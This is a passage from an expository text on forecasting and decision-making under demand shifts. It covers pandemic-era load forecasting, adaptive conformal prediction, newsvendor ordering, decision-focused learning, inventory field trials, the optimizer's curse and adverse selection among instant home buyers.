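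The pandemic's effect on forecast accuracy varied from place to place. *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) found that day-ahead forecast errors grew in Florida and New York after the stay-at-home orders, while California's average error was smaller than a year earlier. *Comparison Analysis of Facebook's Prophet, Amazon's DeepAR+ and CNN-QR Algorithms* (2021) reports almost no change in accuracy for the most popular items of a distributor in Bosnia and Herzegovina, but it averages over the first twelve months of the pandemic, which could hide a few weeks of large errors in spring.

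Farrokhabadi and colleagues organized a competition to find methods that cope with such a break. Teams forecast an unnamed city's hourly electricity demand for 30 test days, from January 18 to February 16, 2021. Each morning they received data up to 8 a.m. and forecast all 24 hours of the following day. Of 239 registered entrants, 20 teams finished. The organizers also entered a simple benchmark that copied the most recent complete day of the same type, such as the last Sunday for a Sunday. Only nine teams clearly beat it. The top five had errors 20% to 30% lower than the benchmark's, and the next four had errors up to 10% lower.

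All the successful teams used data from the most recent days as an input, and most also used it to update their models. The organizers contrast this with earlier load-forecasting competitions, which released data in large blocks and so did not allow daily updating.

De Vilmarest and Goude (2021) describe their winning method in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*. They trained several models on data up to January 1, 2020, to learn the shape of each effect, such as how demand responds to temperature. They then used a Kalman filter, which updates estimates as data arrive, to adjust the weight of each effect but not its shape. After each new observation, the filter moves the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. The moves are larger when the assumed drift in the weights is large relative to the noise in demand.

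| Average error in MW, early 2021 | Linear regression | Additive model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights frozen | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| One change allowed, on March 1, 2020 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Weights drift, pace set on data before 2020 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| Weights drift, pace set on 2020 data | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

An additive model sums separate effects, such as those of temperature and time of year. All the figures, even those for the frozen models, include a correction for the errors from the last 24 available hours. That correction alone cut the frozen neural network's error by 57%.

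Treating the pandemic as a single break on a known date worked for the linear regression but made the other two models worse than versions with frozen weights. Demand probably kept changing after March, so weights that were relearned and then fixed became outdated again. Letting the weights drift helped all three models, but the rate of drift that worked best for 2020 was not the best on earlier data.

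The winning entry had an average error of 10.84 MW, about 1% of the city's average load. It combined many models and gave more weight to those with good recent results. During the month, de Vilmarest and Goude also changed the procedure by hand. On February 8, for example, they relied on one model because it had been by far the best in the previous week. If they had kept their first strategy throughout, the error would have been lower, at 10.51 MW.

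The competition scored single-number forecasts, so its results are not evidence about forecast ranges. It also took place ten months after the break, when every team had most of a year of new data.

### Two delivery companies in March 2020

Instacart, a grocery delivery company, uses a model to predict whether a shopper will find an item on the shelf. Vanian (2020) spoke to the company's machine learning director for *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, and reported that Instacart's metric for this model fell from 93% to 61% starting in mid-March 2020. Customers who normally bought toilet paper now and then had emptied the shelves almost overnight. Instacart had been training the model on several weeks of shoppers' reports of whether they found items, and cut this to at most ten days. It also began updating its predictions every hour instead of every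 three. By June, the metric had recovered to about 85%.

DoorDash, which delivers restaurant meals, forecasts demand for each area and half hour to decide how many drivers it needs. It tunes its forecasts to exceed actual demand for a chosen share of orders, rather than for half of them. Cai (2020), in *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19*, reports that the model began to forecast far too little demand once restrictions closed dining rooms. DoorDash retrained it, and in a three-week test the retrained model kept that share within its target range 95% of the time, compared with 67% for the old model.

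DoorDash got its improvement partly by extending the training period from eight weeks to a year, the opposite of Instacart's change. Giving less weight to data from before the pandemic, or from its chaotic first weeks, made no difference or made the results worse. Each choice may have suited the company's task. DoorDash's model receives recent demand as an input, so it can pick up a new level of demand and use the long history for weekly and daily patterns. For Instacart, shelf stock can turn over in days, so a month-old report about toilet paper is of little use for predicting what is in stock today.

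Training on new data can also introduce errors. DoorDash's engineers found that models trained on pandemic data had learned to treat the rapid growth of spring 2020 as normal, and often forecast too much demand later on. Removing the inputs based on past demand to correct this made the forecasts worse.

Instacart had a quicker fix that didn't require changing the model. The company shows customers an item only if the predicted chance of finding it is above a cutoff. A higher cutoff hides more items but leads to fewer disappointments. Instacart later explained that its models need many observations before they respond to an abrupt shift, so in the meantime it adjusts the cutoffs separately for different retailers, places and categories.

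### When the inputs are forecasts too

A model that uses tomorrow's temperature needs a temperature forecast, and errors in that forecast pass into the result. De Vilmarest and Goude found that the temperature forecasts supplied for the competition were off by 3.00°C on average in 2020. Using the last temperature measured at the same hour gave a smaller average error, 2.11°C. The supplied forecasts' errors persisted from one day to the next, so the team could predict part of them from recent ones and reduce the average error to 1.69°C.

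A model that treats the temperature forecast as certain also gives ranges that are too narrow. Suppose a utility's load rises by 20 MW for each degree, its model is typically off by 40 MW when the temperature is right, and the temperature forecast is typically off by 3°C. The temperature error adds 60 MW. If the two errors are independent, the typical total error is √(40² + 60²), or about 72 MW. An 80% range that allows only for the 40 MW extends 51 MW each way and contains about 52% of outcomes. To account for both errors, the utility can run the model on many possible temperatures and pool the resulting ranges.

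Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, measured how quickly forecasts get worse as their inputs become less accurate. They forecast electricity demand a day ahead and gave the models the true future values of inputs such as temperature, then added random noise to those values. One unit of noise was about as large as the error of a simple ARIMA forecast of the input. The table shows average percentage errors for Chronos-2, which they fine-tuned on each dataset, and TimesNet, a neural network they trained from scratch.

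| Future inputs | Chronos-2, California | TimesNet, California | Chronos-2, New England | TimesNet, New England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.55 | 3.08 | 3.23 | 4.02 |
| Exact | 2.13 | 2.40 | 1.67 | 1.91 |
| Half a unit of noise | 2.32 | 2.43 | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| One unit | 2.60 | 2.50 | 2.46 | 2.19 |
| Five units | 3.75 | 3.72 | 7.29 | 5.17 |

With exact inputs, Chronos-2 was the most accurate model. With one unit of noise added, TimesNet was more accurate on both grids, and in California Chronos-2 would have done slightly better with no future inputs. A company that tests models on recorded weather may therefore pick the wrong one, and will overestimate how accurate its forecasts will be. The noise was also easier to handle than real weather errors because it was independent from hour to hour and centered on zero, whereas a real forecast that misses a cold front is too warm for the whole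 day.

### Adjusting the range after each outcome

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposes a way to keep forecast ranges reliable without knowing how conditions will change. The method can be used with any forecasting model. For a 90% range, the target miss rate is 0.1, and the method uses an adjustable level that starts at 0.1.

1. Collect recent errors, measured as the distance between forecast and outcome.
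2. Find the distance that held the share of past errors equal to one minus the level. At a level of 0.1, it is the distance that held 90% of them.
3. Give the new forecast plus or minus that distance as the range.
4. When the outcome arrives, record 1 if it fell outside the range (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside.
5. Update the level and go back to step 1.

The update is one line:

new level = old level + step size × (target miss rate − miss)

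With a step size of 0.05, a miss changes the level by 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.045, and a hit changes it by 0.05 × (0.1 − 0) = +0.005. One miss lowers the level from 0.1 to 0.055, so the next range uses the distance that contained 94.5% of past errors. Nine hits undo one miss, which matches the one miss in ten expected of a 90% range.

Suppose demand jumps and three outcomes in a row fall outside the forecast range. The level drops from 0.1 to 0.055, then 0.010, then −0.035. When the level is below zero, the method returns an unlimited range, which contains any outcome. Each following period therefore counts as a hit, and the level takes seven periods to return to zero. An unlimited range is useless for ordering stock, so a planner would need to cap it or switch to judgment.

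Gibbs and Candès proved that the share of misses approaches the target however the data behave. The level can never go more than one step below zero or above one, so misses and hits have to balance out over time. With a starting level of 0.1, the gap between the actual miss rate and the target after T outcomes is at most

(0.9 + step size) ÷ (step size × T)

For a step of 0.05, the gap between the miss rate and 10% is at most 19 ÷ T, where T is the number of outcomes. After 1,000 outcomes, the miss rate is within 1.9 percentage points of 10%. After 60 outcomes, or five years of monthly forecasts, the gap could be as much as 32 points, so the guarantee allows a 90% range to miss 42% of the time.

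*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than ordinary conformal methods offer when conditions are stable, because coverage holds only on average over the whole stream of data. A method could miss every day of a crisis, when misses cost a buyer the most, and still reach its average coverage by giving ranges that are too wide in the quiet months.

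Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, using a step size of 0.005 and a standard volatility model refitted each day on about five years of data. The adaptive 90% ranges stayed close to their target coverage for all 12 stocks. Ranges with a fixed level clearly missed it for some, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. Coverage was measured over windows of 500 trading days, so a failure lasting a few weeks would barely show.

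The step size sets the same trade-off as the smoothing weight in the warehouse. At 0.005, it takes 23 misses in a row to push the level below zero, so the ranges are stable but slow to widen. At 0.05, they widen quickly but swing after a few unlucky weeks. According to Gibbs and Candès's analysis, the best step is larger when conditions shift more, but a firm learns how much they shifted only afterwards. Some later methods therefore adjust the step size over time or combine several versions. The same trade-off applies to a model that updates its forecasts, and the American lender Upstart later had trouble with a credit model that overreacted.

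### Outcomes that arrive months later

The method can update only after an outcome is known, which takes six months for a forecast made six months ahead. Suppose a firm forecasts monthly demand that far ahead, and demand jumps in February. The firm issued its ranges for February to July before the jump, and all six miss. The August range is the first the method can widen. By then, the firm may already have ordered materials and hired staff for the earlier months.

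The late misses then cause a second problem. Each of the six lowers the level by 0.045, which takes it from 0.1 to −0.17. Each monthly hit raises it by only 0.005, so it needs 34 hits, or almost three years, to return to zero. The forecasting model may have adapted to the new demand within a few months, but the method would keep penalizing it for forecasts made under the old conditions.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) frames the problem as whether a late outcome still applies to the period the firm is now forecasting. It does when the series changes slowly, but after a jump it may describe conditions that no longer exist. Some newer methods use the link between errors in short-range and long-range forecasts. If the one-month forecast for March missed badly, the six-month forecast for August is probably unreliable too, and the firm can learn this in March.

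The theory for late outcomes is less discouraging than the example because it again concerns the long run. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) applies a delayed update to weather forecasts and proves that the delay widens the gap in the miss rate by at most the length of the delay divided by the number of outcomes. For a ten-day forecast made daily for three years, this limit is under one percentage point. For the firm with a six-month delay and 60 monthly outcomes, it is 10 points. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026), which covers groups of related series, also finds that its error bounds loosen in proportion to the longest delay, though its experiments use only the shortest delay.

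Huang and colleagues try to avoid the wait for outcomes by using the inputs, which are available immediately. They leave the main forecasting model fixed and add a small correction to its output. A gate controls how much of the correction to apply, and when it is closed, the original forecast stays the same. The method keeps a range of plausible corrections and checks whether they differ from one another more on the new inputs than on the old ones, which would suggest that conditions have changed. When outcomes arrive, it updates cautiously, because large updates based on late outcomes can fit the model to conditions that have already passed. In their tests on several kinds of neural network, the method improved both accuracy and stability.

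Their error bound includes a term for changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, and nobody can estimate that term without outcome data. The fan retailer can therefore detect a heat wave outside its records by watching the inputs. But if customers start working from home and buy more fans at the same temperature, the retailer will learn this only from its sales.

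## From a predicted range to an order quantity or plant size

A firm with a forecast distribution still has to choose one order quantity or plant size. The fan retailer chose the 80% quantile because a missed sale cost it four times as much as an unsold fan. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after a newspaper seller who buys the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. The economist Francis Edgeworth used similar reasoning in 1888 to work out how much cash a bank should hold for withdrawals.

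### Why the best order is a quantile

Let cu be the cost of each unit the firm is short and co the cost of each unit left over. F(Q) is the probability that demand is at or below Q. Suppose the firm plans to order Q units and considers one more. With probability 1 − F(Q), a customer wants the extra unit and the firm saves cu. With probability F(Q), the unit is left over and the firm loses co. The extra unit is worth ordering as long as

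cu × (1 − F(Q)) > co × F(Q)

The left side shrinks and the right side grows as Q rises, so the firm should stop where they are equal:

F(Q) = cu ÷ (cu + co)

The right-hand side is the critical ratio, and the best order is the demand quantile at that level.

Pinball loss at this level is proportional to the firm's cost. Multiplying the loss by cu + co gives cu for each missing unit and co for each unit left over. With cu at $40 and co at $10, the firm's cost is 50 times the pinball loss at the 80% level. *Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor* (2026) therefore treats ordering as quantile regression, in which a model learns the order quantity directly from past demand and inputs such as price or season.

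A firm with one critical ratio, such as 80%, should compare models on pinball loss at that level, because the model with the better CRPS over all levels may be worse at that one. If the ratio is 98%, a model that outputs quantiles only up to 90% doesn't give the firm the number it needs.

A proof in *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) also shows that a wrong order adds a cost of (cu + co) times the area between F and the critical ratio, measured from the best order to the actual one. Near the best order, F is close to the critical ratio, so a small mistake costs little. Further away, each additional unit of error costs more, up to a limit of co per unit for orders that are too large and cu per unit for orders that are too small.

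### A wrong spread and a wrong level

Suppose cu is $40, co is $10, and demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200. The 80% quantile of a bell curve is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so the best order is 1,168. The expected cost of any order Q is

co × (Q − mean) + (cu + co) × standard deviation × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))]

Here z is the distance from the mean to Q in standard deviations, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the probability of falling below z.

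| Situation | Order | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is right | 1,168 | $2,800 |
| The buyer ignores the distribution and orders the mean | 1,000 | $3,990 |
| The model states a standard deviation of 100 | 1,084 | $3,075 |
| Mean demand has fallen to 600 and nobody has noticed | 1,168 | $5,690 |
| Mean demand has risen to 1,400 and nobody has noticed | 1,168 | $9,880 |

Halving the stated spread adds $275, or about 10%, to the cost. The unnoticed fall in demand adds $2,890 to the $2,800 that a firm would still pay if it knew about the fall and ordered 768 units. The unnoticed rise adds even more, because each missing unit costs four times as much as a leftover one.

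An error in estimated mean demand changes the order by the full size of the error, while an error in the standard deviation changes it by only 0.84 times the error. Understating the standard deviation by 100 units lowers the order by 84 units, the same as missing an 84-unit rise in mean demand. At these costs, the firm would gain more from noticing the fall in demand a few weeks earlier than from recalibrating its ranges.

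When running short is extremely expensive, understating the spread can cost more than missing a fall in demand. If cu were $990 instead of $40, the critical ratio would be 99% and the best order 1,465, with an expected cost of $5,330. Halving the stated spread would raise that cost to $14,420, while the unnoticed fall would raise it to $8,650. A hospital that stocks blood therefore has more reason than a shop to worry about its ranges.

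Firms often don't know cu. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes ordering at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which can't observe how many customers would have bought an out-of-stock product. Alibaba instead tracks the share of days that end with no stock and the average time goods stay in the warehouse. In one test, the training objective gave equal weight to cutting the stockout rate by one percentage point and cutting storage time by about two days. A choice like this sets the critical ratio indirectly. In the example above, a firm that put cu at $20 instead of $40 would order 1,086 units, which would do about as much harm as the halved spread.

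### One plant, many months

A plant is a single choice that has to serve many periods. Suppose each unit of monthly capacity costs $1,200 to build, lasts 120 months and earns $50 whenever the plant uses it. Leaving interest aside, it costs $10 a month. An idle unit therefore loses $10, and each unit of demand that the plant is too small to meet loses $50 − $10 = $40. The marginal argument now runs over all the months together, and the best size K satisfies

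average of F(K) over the 120 months = cu ÷ (cu + co)

The firm pools the 120 monthly distributions and sets capacity at the 80% quantile of the pool. If every month has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, that capacity is again 1,168. If the product can't be stored, this calculation needs only each month's own distribution, because correlation between errors in different months doesn't change the average cost.

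The risk over the plant's whole life does depend on how forecast errors in different months are correlated. Suppose the firm can repay its loan only if demand averages at least 900 a month. Each month's forecast is perfectly calibrated in every row below, and only the correlation differs.

| Correlation between monthly errors | 80% range for total demand over 120 months | Chance that demand averages under 900 |
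|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117,200–122,800 | Almost none |
| 0.1 | 109,900–130,100 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 98,200–141,800 | 24% |
| 1 | 89,200–150,800 | 31% |

If the monthly errors are independent, months that are too high and too low tend to cancel out. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the errors makes the range for the total more than three times as wide. Forecasts made on one date for the next ten years share the same estimate of the level and the trend. If one month is too high, the others probably are too, so the lower rows are likely to be closer to the truth. The newsvendor rule also minimizes the average cost over many decisions, which is of little help to a firm that builds only one plant.

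Adding up the monthly ranges gives the wrong range for the total unless all the errors move together. The 80% quantiles of the 120 months add up to about 140,200, but if the errors are independent, the 80% quantile of the total is about 121,800. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues proved in *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) that separate distributions for each period can't answer questions about totals, because infinitely many sets of possible paths share the same monthly distributions and give different answers. To estimate the total, a planner needs either a model that produces whole paths from the first month to the last or an assumption about how the months are linked. Two-thirds of the foundation models in their survey give only a single number or a probability curve for each period.

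*PathFM* (2026) takes one set of Chronos-2 quantiles for solar output and builds paths from it in two ways, one with independent steps and one in which all steps rise and fall together. Both sets of paths agree fully with the forecast, but a battery owner who needs to know how long a cloudy spell might last would plan very differently for each.

Stock with a long delivery time raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Suppose deliveries take four weeks and the typical weekly error is 200 units. The usual rule assumes that weekly errors are independent and multiplies the weekly error by the square root of the number of weeks. This gives a four-week error of 400 units and a buffer of 337 at the 80% level. If every pair of weekly errors has a correlation of 0.5, the four-week error is 632 and the buffer should be 532. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), the winning report from an inventory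 contest called VN2, warns that errors over the delivery period can be positively correlated even when demand itself is only weakly related from week to week. A retailer can avoid assuming independence by forecasting four-week totals and measuring past errors on those totals, but the owner of a ten-year plant has too few past ten-year totals to do this.

*Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and heavy-tailed forecast errors* (2026) tests a buffer rule that allows for persistent errors, among other things. The rule cut average stock by 185 units per product, but the share of weeks with a stockout rose by 0.83 percentage points, so part of the saving came from accepting more shortages.

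### Training a model on the cost of the decision

Most firms train a model to forecast accurately and then feed the forecast into a decision rule, but a more accurate forecast can lead to a worse decision. Suppose a firm must build at one of two sites, which would actually cost $10 million and $12 million. If one model forecasts $5 million and $6 million, both figures are far too low, but the firm still picks the cheaper site. If another forecasts $11.5 million and $11 million, its figures are much closer, but the firm picks the more expensive site and wastes $2 million.

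Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed training the model to minimize that waste. Their SPO loss is the true cost of the decision the forecast leads to, minus the true cost of the best decision. In the example, it is zero for the first model and $2 million for the second. A small change in the forecast usually leaves the decision, and therefore the loss, unchanged, which makes it hard to determine during training how to adjust the forecast. They therefore derived a substitute, SPO+, which is never smaller than the true loss and changes gradually with the forecast. They proved that, under mild conditions, it leads to the same forecasts as the original loss when there is enough data.

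For a single product with no limit on the order, pinball loss at the critical ratio equals the decision cost, so SPO+ offers no advantage. Decision-focused training such as SPO+ becomes worth considering when choosing one option limits the others, as when a budget covers only some of the proposed projects.

The gains from decision-focused training depend on whether the model can represent the real relationship. A straight-line model of a curved relationship will be wrong somewhere, and decision-focused training puts the errors where they do least harm. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves that, for a broad class of problems, the ordinary two-step method does better when the model has the right form and plenty of data. A firm rarely knows which case it is in, but it can test both methods on held-out data.

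*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) shows how much the approach can gain and how it can fail. In its artificial tests, a linear model forecast either the cost of each link in a road grid, to find the cheapest route, or the value of 100 items, to choose which to include within a limited capacity. The true relationships were strongly curved. After training, the researchers changed the task but not the process that generated the costs. The table gives the extra cost or lost value as a percentage of the best possible result. PEAR, the paper's own method, trains on the part of the forecast error that can change the decision.

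| Task | Trained on squared error | SPO+ | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same route as in training | 15.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Different start and end | 14.0 | 43.4 | 21.4 |
| Same capacity as in training | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Capacity cut from 50% to 30% | 4.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Capacity raised from 50% to 90% | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

On the trained route, SPO+ cut waste by more than two-thirds. On the new route, it was three times as wasteful as the ordinary model because it had learned little about roads that never affected its old decisions. The ordinary model had learned all the roads about equally well. When the true relationship was nearly straight, the methods performed almost identically on the trained route (0.14% for squared error and 0.12% for SPO+), as expected from the theory.

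Firms change their tasks often, for instance when they open a warehouse or cut a budget. A forecast trained for accuracy can also serve staffing and cash planning, but a decision-focused model may be useless for them. Lee and colleagues found a smaller gain when the task was to choose which buildings to invest in, using real data on 372 properties. The waste was 1.22% with squared error, 0.72% with SPO+ and 0.51% with PEAR, but results varied between runs by more than these gaps.

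Some retailers train a network to output the order itself. Such a network may learn noise when data are scarce, so researchers often build inventory theory into it. In *Deep Learning for Perishable Inventory Systems with Human Knowledge* (2026), a network with this structure had consistently lower costs than one that learned orders from scratch. Alibaba's network sets a target stock level, and the system orders the difference between that level and what the firm already has. A firm that works this way may have no forecast distribution to check against outcomes, and must then judge the system by the resulting stock levels and shortages.

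### Field evidence that better systems pay

The strongest recent trial took place in Sierra Leone, where the government sends free medicines for mothers and young children to clinics once a quarter. Officials had forecast each clinic's needs from its average use over the previous three months, and about 42% of clinics' requests went unfilled. Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, replaced these forecasts with a random forest trained on pooled data from all clinics, which gave more weight to clinics likely to run short. An optimization program then divided the national stock to minimize expected unmet demand.

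The government used the system in five of 16 districts, chosen at random, for one quarter of 2023. The researchers estimate that patients in those districts received 19% more of the allocated products than they otherwise would have. Estimates from other methods ranged from 15% to 27%, and a comparison with products outside the system gave 18%. Clinics that had previously run out of stock gained 32%. The number of stockouts did not fall significantly. The server cost $30 a month.

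Five districts and one quarter are a small sample, but the methods agree, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The trial changed the forecasts, the data cleaning and the allocation rule at once, so nobody can tell how much of the 19% came from better forecasts. The researchers also found that forecasts beyond one quarter were too noisy to be useful.

Alibaba's evidence covers more products but is less well controlled. In July 2024 the company tried its ordering network on 10% of its imported products, chosen because their stock was in poor shape. Storage time fell by 9.5 days relative to other products, but some of the chosen products would probably have improved anyway. In April 2025 it moved all imported and 87% of domestic products to the network and compared the results with a simulation of the old system. Storage time fell by one day for imported products and two for domestic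 ones, with no distinguishable change in stockouts. Alibaba estimates that this saves 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs, or less than 0.3% of the value of the stock, which is about 5 billion yuan. This is a smaller gain than the pilot suggested.

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ORPR*, report a 30-day test at JD.com, another Chinese retailer, in September 2025. Managers picked 331 snack products, and the researchers matched them with similar ones still on the old system. Holding costs were 30% lower for the test products, and they were in stock 2.3 percentage points more often. Measured against the same month a year earlier, however, the cost advantage shrinks to 18 points and the in-stock advantage to 0.5 points. In the company's offline tests, the new system cut total cost by 9.7% against JD.com's existing method. All the methods tested used the same demand forecasts, so this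 saving came entirely from the way the new system turned forecasts into orders.

Few studies change only the forecast. *FAME* (2026) does so in a replay of past data, keeping the ordering policy and capacity limits fixed. Its forecasts cut simulated stockouts by 6.4% and excess stock by 3.7% compared with the company's existing way of choosing forecasts, but a replay can't show how staff or suppliers would have reacted. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a live experiment at a spare-parts chain that also changed only the forecast fed to the ordering algorithm. Profit rose by 4.92%, but the forecast changes came from the chain's merchants, not from a better model.

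Better accuracy scores don't guarantee lower costs. In simulations of car spare parts, which sell rarely and irregularly, *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026) found that old methods designed for irregular demand could cost substantially less than methods with better accuracy scores. The ranking changed once the researchers counted rush orders and service levels. One reason is that common accuracy scores favor models that predict the typical outcome, which is zero for a part that rarely sells, while the firm's costs depend on the rare days when someone needs the part.

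A randomized trial of two forecasters can misstate the gain from replacing one with the other, according to *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025). If products share limited warehouse space, those assigned to the forecaster that predicts higher demand take space from the rest, which makes the other forecaster look worse than it is. Randomizing by product therefore tends to overstate the gain. Switching the whole warehouse back and forth between the forecasters tends to understate it, because stock ordered under one is still on the shelves under the other. If the forecasters differ mainly in the spread they predict, randomizing by product is nearly accurate in large trials, and switching back and forth typically overstates the gain.

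## How acting on forecasts biases results and later data

When a firm builds the project with the highest forecast, or buys from the owners who accept its offers, the forecasts it acts on are more likely than the rest to be too high. Its decisions also determine which data it collects, since a shop can't record sales of a product that has run out. An unbiased model can therefore lead to disappointing results, and the data the firm collects can bias the next model.

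### Why the best-looking project disappoints

Suppose a firm can choose among ten projects, each actually worth $100 million. Its forecasts are right on average, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20 million. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest forecast will average about $131 million. If the firm builds that project, it gets $100 million, about $31 million less than the average highest forecast.

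*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when an organization picks the option with the highest forecast, the result should be expected to fall short of that forecast, even if every forecast is unbiased. This shortfall, called the optimizer's curse, grows with the number of options. If forecast errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $20 million, it averages $11 million when choosing between two equally good projects and $50 million when choosing among a hundred.

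The shortfall is smaller when one option is better than the others. For three equal options, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the forecast error, or $17 million here. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the firm picks the best option 73% of the time and the shortfall is 0.54 standard deviations, or $11 million. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original paper, which had put the second shortfall at 0.22 standard deviations.

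The remedy is to pull each forecast toward what such projects are usually worth, which statisticians call the prior mean:

corrected forecast = prior mean + weight × (forecast − prior mean)

weight = (spread of true values)² ÷ [(spread of true values)² + (spread of forecast errors)²]

Both spreads are standard deviations. If the projects' true values hardly differ, most of the variation in the forecasts is error, so the weight is small. The table shows the average result for ten projects with a prior mean of $100 million and an error spread of $20 million.

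| Spread of true values | Highest forecast | Weight | Corrected forecast and actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $131 million | 0 | $100 million |
| $10 million | $134 million | 0.2 | $107 million |
| $20 million | $144 million | 0.5 | $122 million |
| $40 million | $169 million | 0.8 | $155 million |

If all the forecasts are equally accurate, the correction leaves their ranking unchanged, but it can still prevent a bad investment. In the second row, a project that costs $110 million looks profitable before the correction and unprofitable after it. If the forecasts differ in accuracy, the ranking can change too. Suppose true values have a spread of $10 million. A forecast of $130 million with an error of $30 million shrinks to $103 million, while a forecast of $120 million with an error of $10 million shrinks only to $110 million, so the firm should choose the second project.

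The correction works only if the firm estimates the prior mean and both spreads well. If it believed such projects were usually worth $120 million, its corrected forecast in the second row would be $123 million, or $16 million too high. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) describes a version that shrinks forecasts toward a mix of the prior mean and the average of the current forecasts. This version protects against a poor prior, but not against an error that all the forecasts share, as when a model assumes in every forecast that a boom will continue.

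A firm's own track record can also mislead it, because the firm has outcomes only for the projects it built. In the ten-project example, the forecasts for those projects were $31 million too high on average. If the firm subtracted $31 million from every new forecast, it would value a typical $100 million project at $69 million. The recalibration curves described earlier have the same problem if a firm fits them only to options it chose.

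Online companies face the winner's curse when they run many experiments and keep the changes that did best. Mudd and four co-authors (2025) point out that using the same experiment to choose a change and measure its effect overstates the effect, especially when the data are noisy or the true effect is small. Their method adds a shrinkage factor for each experiment, so the results depend less on the choice of prior. A firm that picks the best of many forecasting models can avoid the problem by testing that model again on new data, though this delays the decision.

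### When sellers choose which offers to accept

A company that offers to buy homes at prices set by a model has a similar problem, except that the sellers do the selecting. Suppose its offers are right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 5% of the home's value. If owners know what their homes are worth and accept only offers above that value, half of them accept. The upper half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the company overpays by about 4% on the homes it buys. Its low offers don't offset this because owners reject them.

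These losses are called adverse selection. If the company cut all offers by 4%, only 21% of owners would accept, and it would still overpay by 2.8%. It can make money only if some owners will take less than their home is worth, for example because they must move quickly. The next table assumes that every owner would give up 6% of the home's value for a fast sale.

| Discount built into the offer | Owners who accept | Average price paid, relative to true value |
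|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 1.1% above |
| 3% | 73% | 0.7% below |
| 6% | 50% | 2.0% below |
| 9% | 27% | 2.9% below |

A company that offers 6% less than its estimate of a home's value and plans on a 6% margin will get 2%. The gap between planned and actual margin grows as the company demands a larger discount, because the only owners who still accept are those whose homes it has badly overvalued.

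### Evidence from instant home buyers

*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) studies iBuyers, companies that use an automated valuation to make a cash offer on a home within hours, then list and resell it. Opendoor is an iBuyer, as was Zillow until November 2021. The study uses deeds and listings from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, near Atlanta. The deeds include more than 6,000 iBuyer purchases and sales. In Phoenix, iBuyers' share of home sales rose from about 1% in 2015 to about 6% in 2018.

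The iBuyers resold homes for about 5% more than they had paid. Compared with similar homes in the same zip code and quarter, they bought for 3.6% less, or about $9,000 on an average home, and sold for 1.6% more. The 5% spread leaves out the fee that iBuyers charged sellers and their costs for staff, financing and property taxes, so it is not a measure of profit.

Buchak and colleagues measured how hard homes were to price by the errors of a simple price model fitted to sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers existed. Homes on large lots, for example, were harder to price. The iBuyers bought no homes in the hardest-to-price quartile, even in areas where they were active. They may have avoided these homes for reasons other than pricing difficulty, but their returns were also lowest on the harder homes they did buy, as adverse selection would predict. Recorded features such as size and age,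 together with local price trends, explained over 80% of the variation in iBuyers' prices but only 68% in other sales. Other buyers were probably using information that iBuyers' algorithms lacked, such as the view or a neglected house next door.

The researchers then built a model of a housing market in which some owners are in a hurry to sell. About 11% of homes have a defect that the owner knows about and the iBuyer may miss. They set the model's unknown values so that its results matched the 2018 data, then changed one feature at a time.

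| iBuyer in the model | Share of home sales |
|---|---|
| As in 2018, closing in 15 days | About 5% |
| Can't tell good homes from bad | Just above 1% |
| Just as accurate, but 10 days slower | Below 1% |
| Rents out each home until it sells | About 14% |
| Has perfect technology | At most 20% |

An iBuyer that can't tell good homes from those with a hidden defect has to lower all its offers. Owners of good homes then list them on the open market instead, and the iBuyer must lower its offers again because a larger share of the remaining homes have the defect. In the model, the defect costs only $1,490 to repair on a $250,000 home, but it has this effect because iBuyers' margins are thin.

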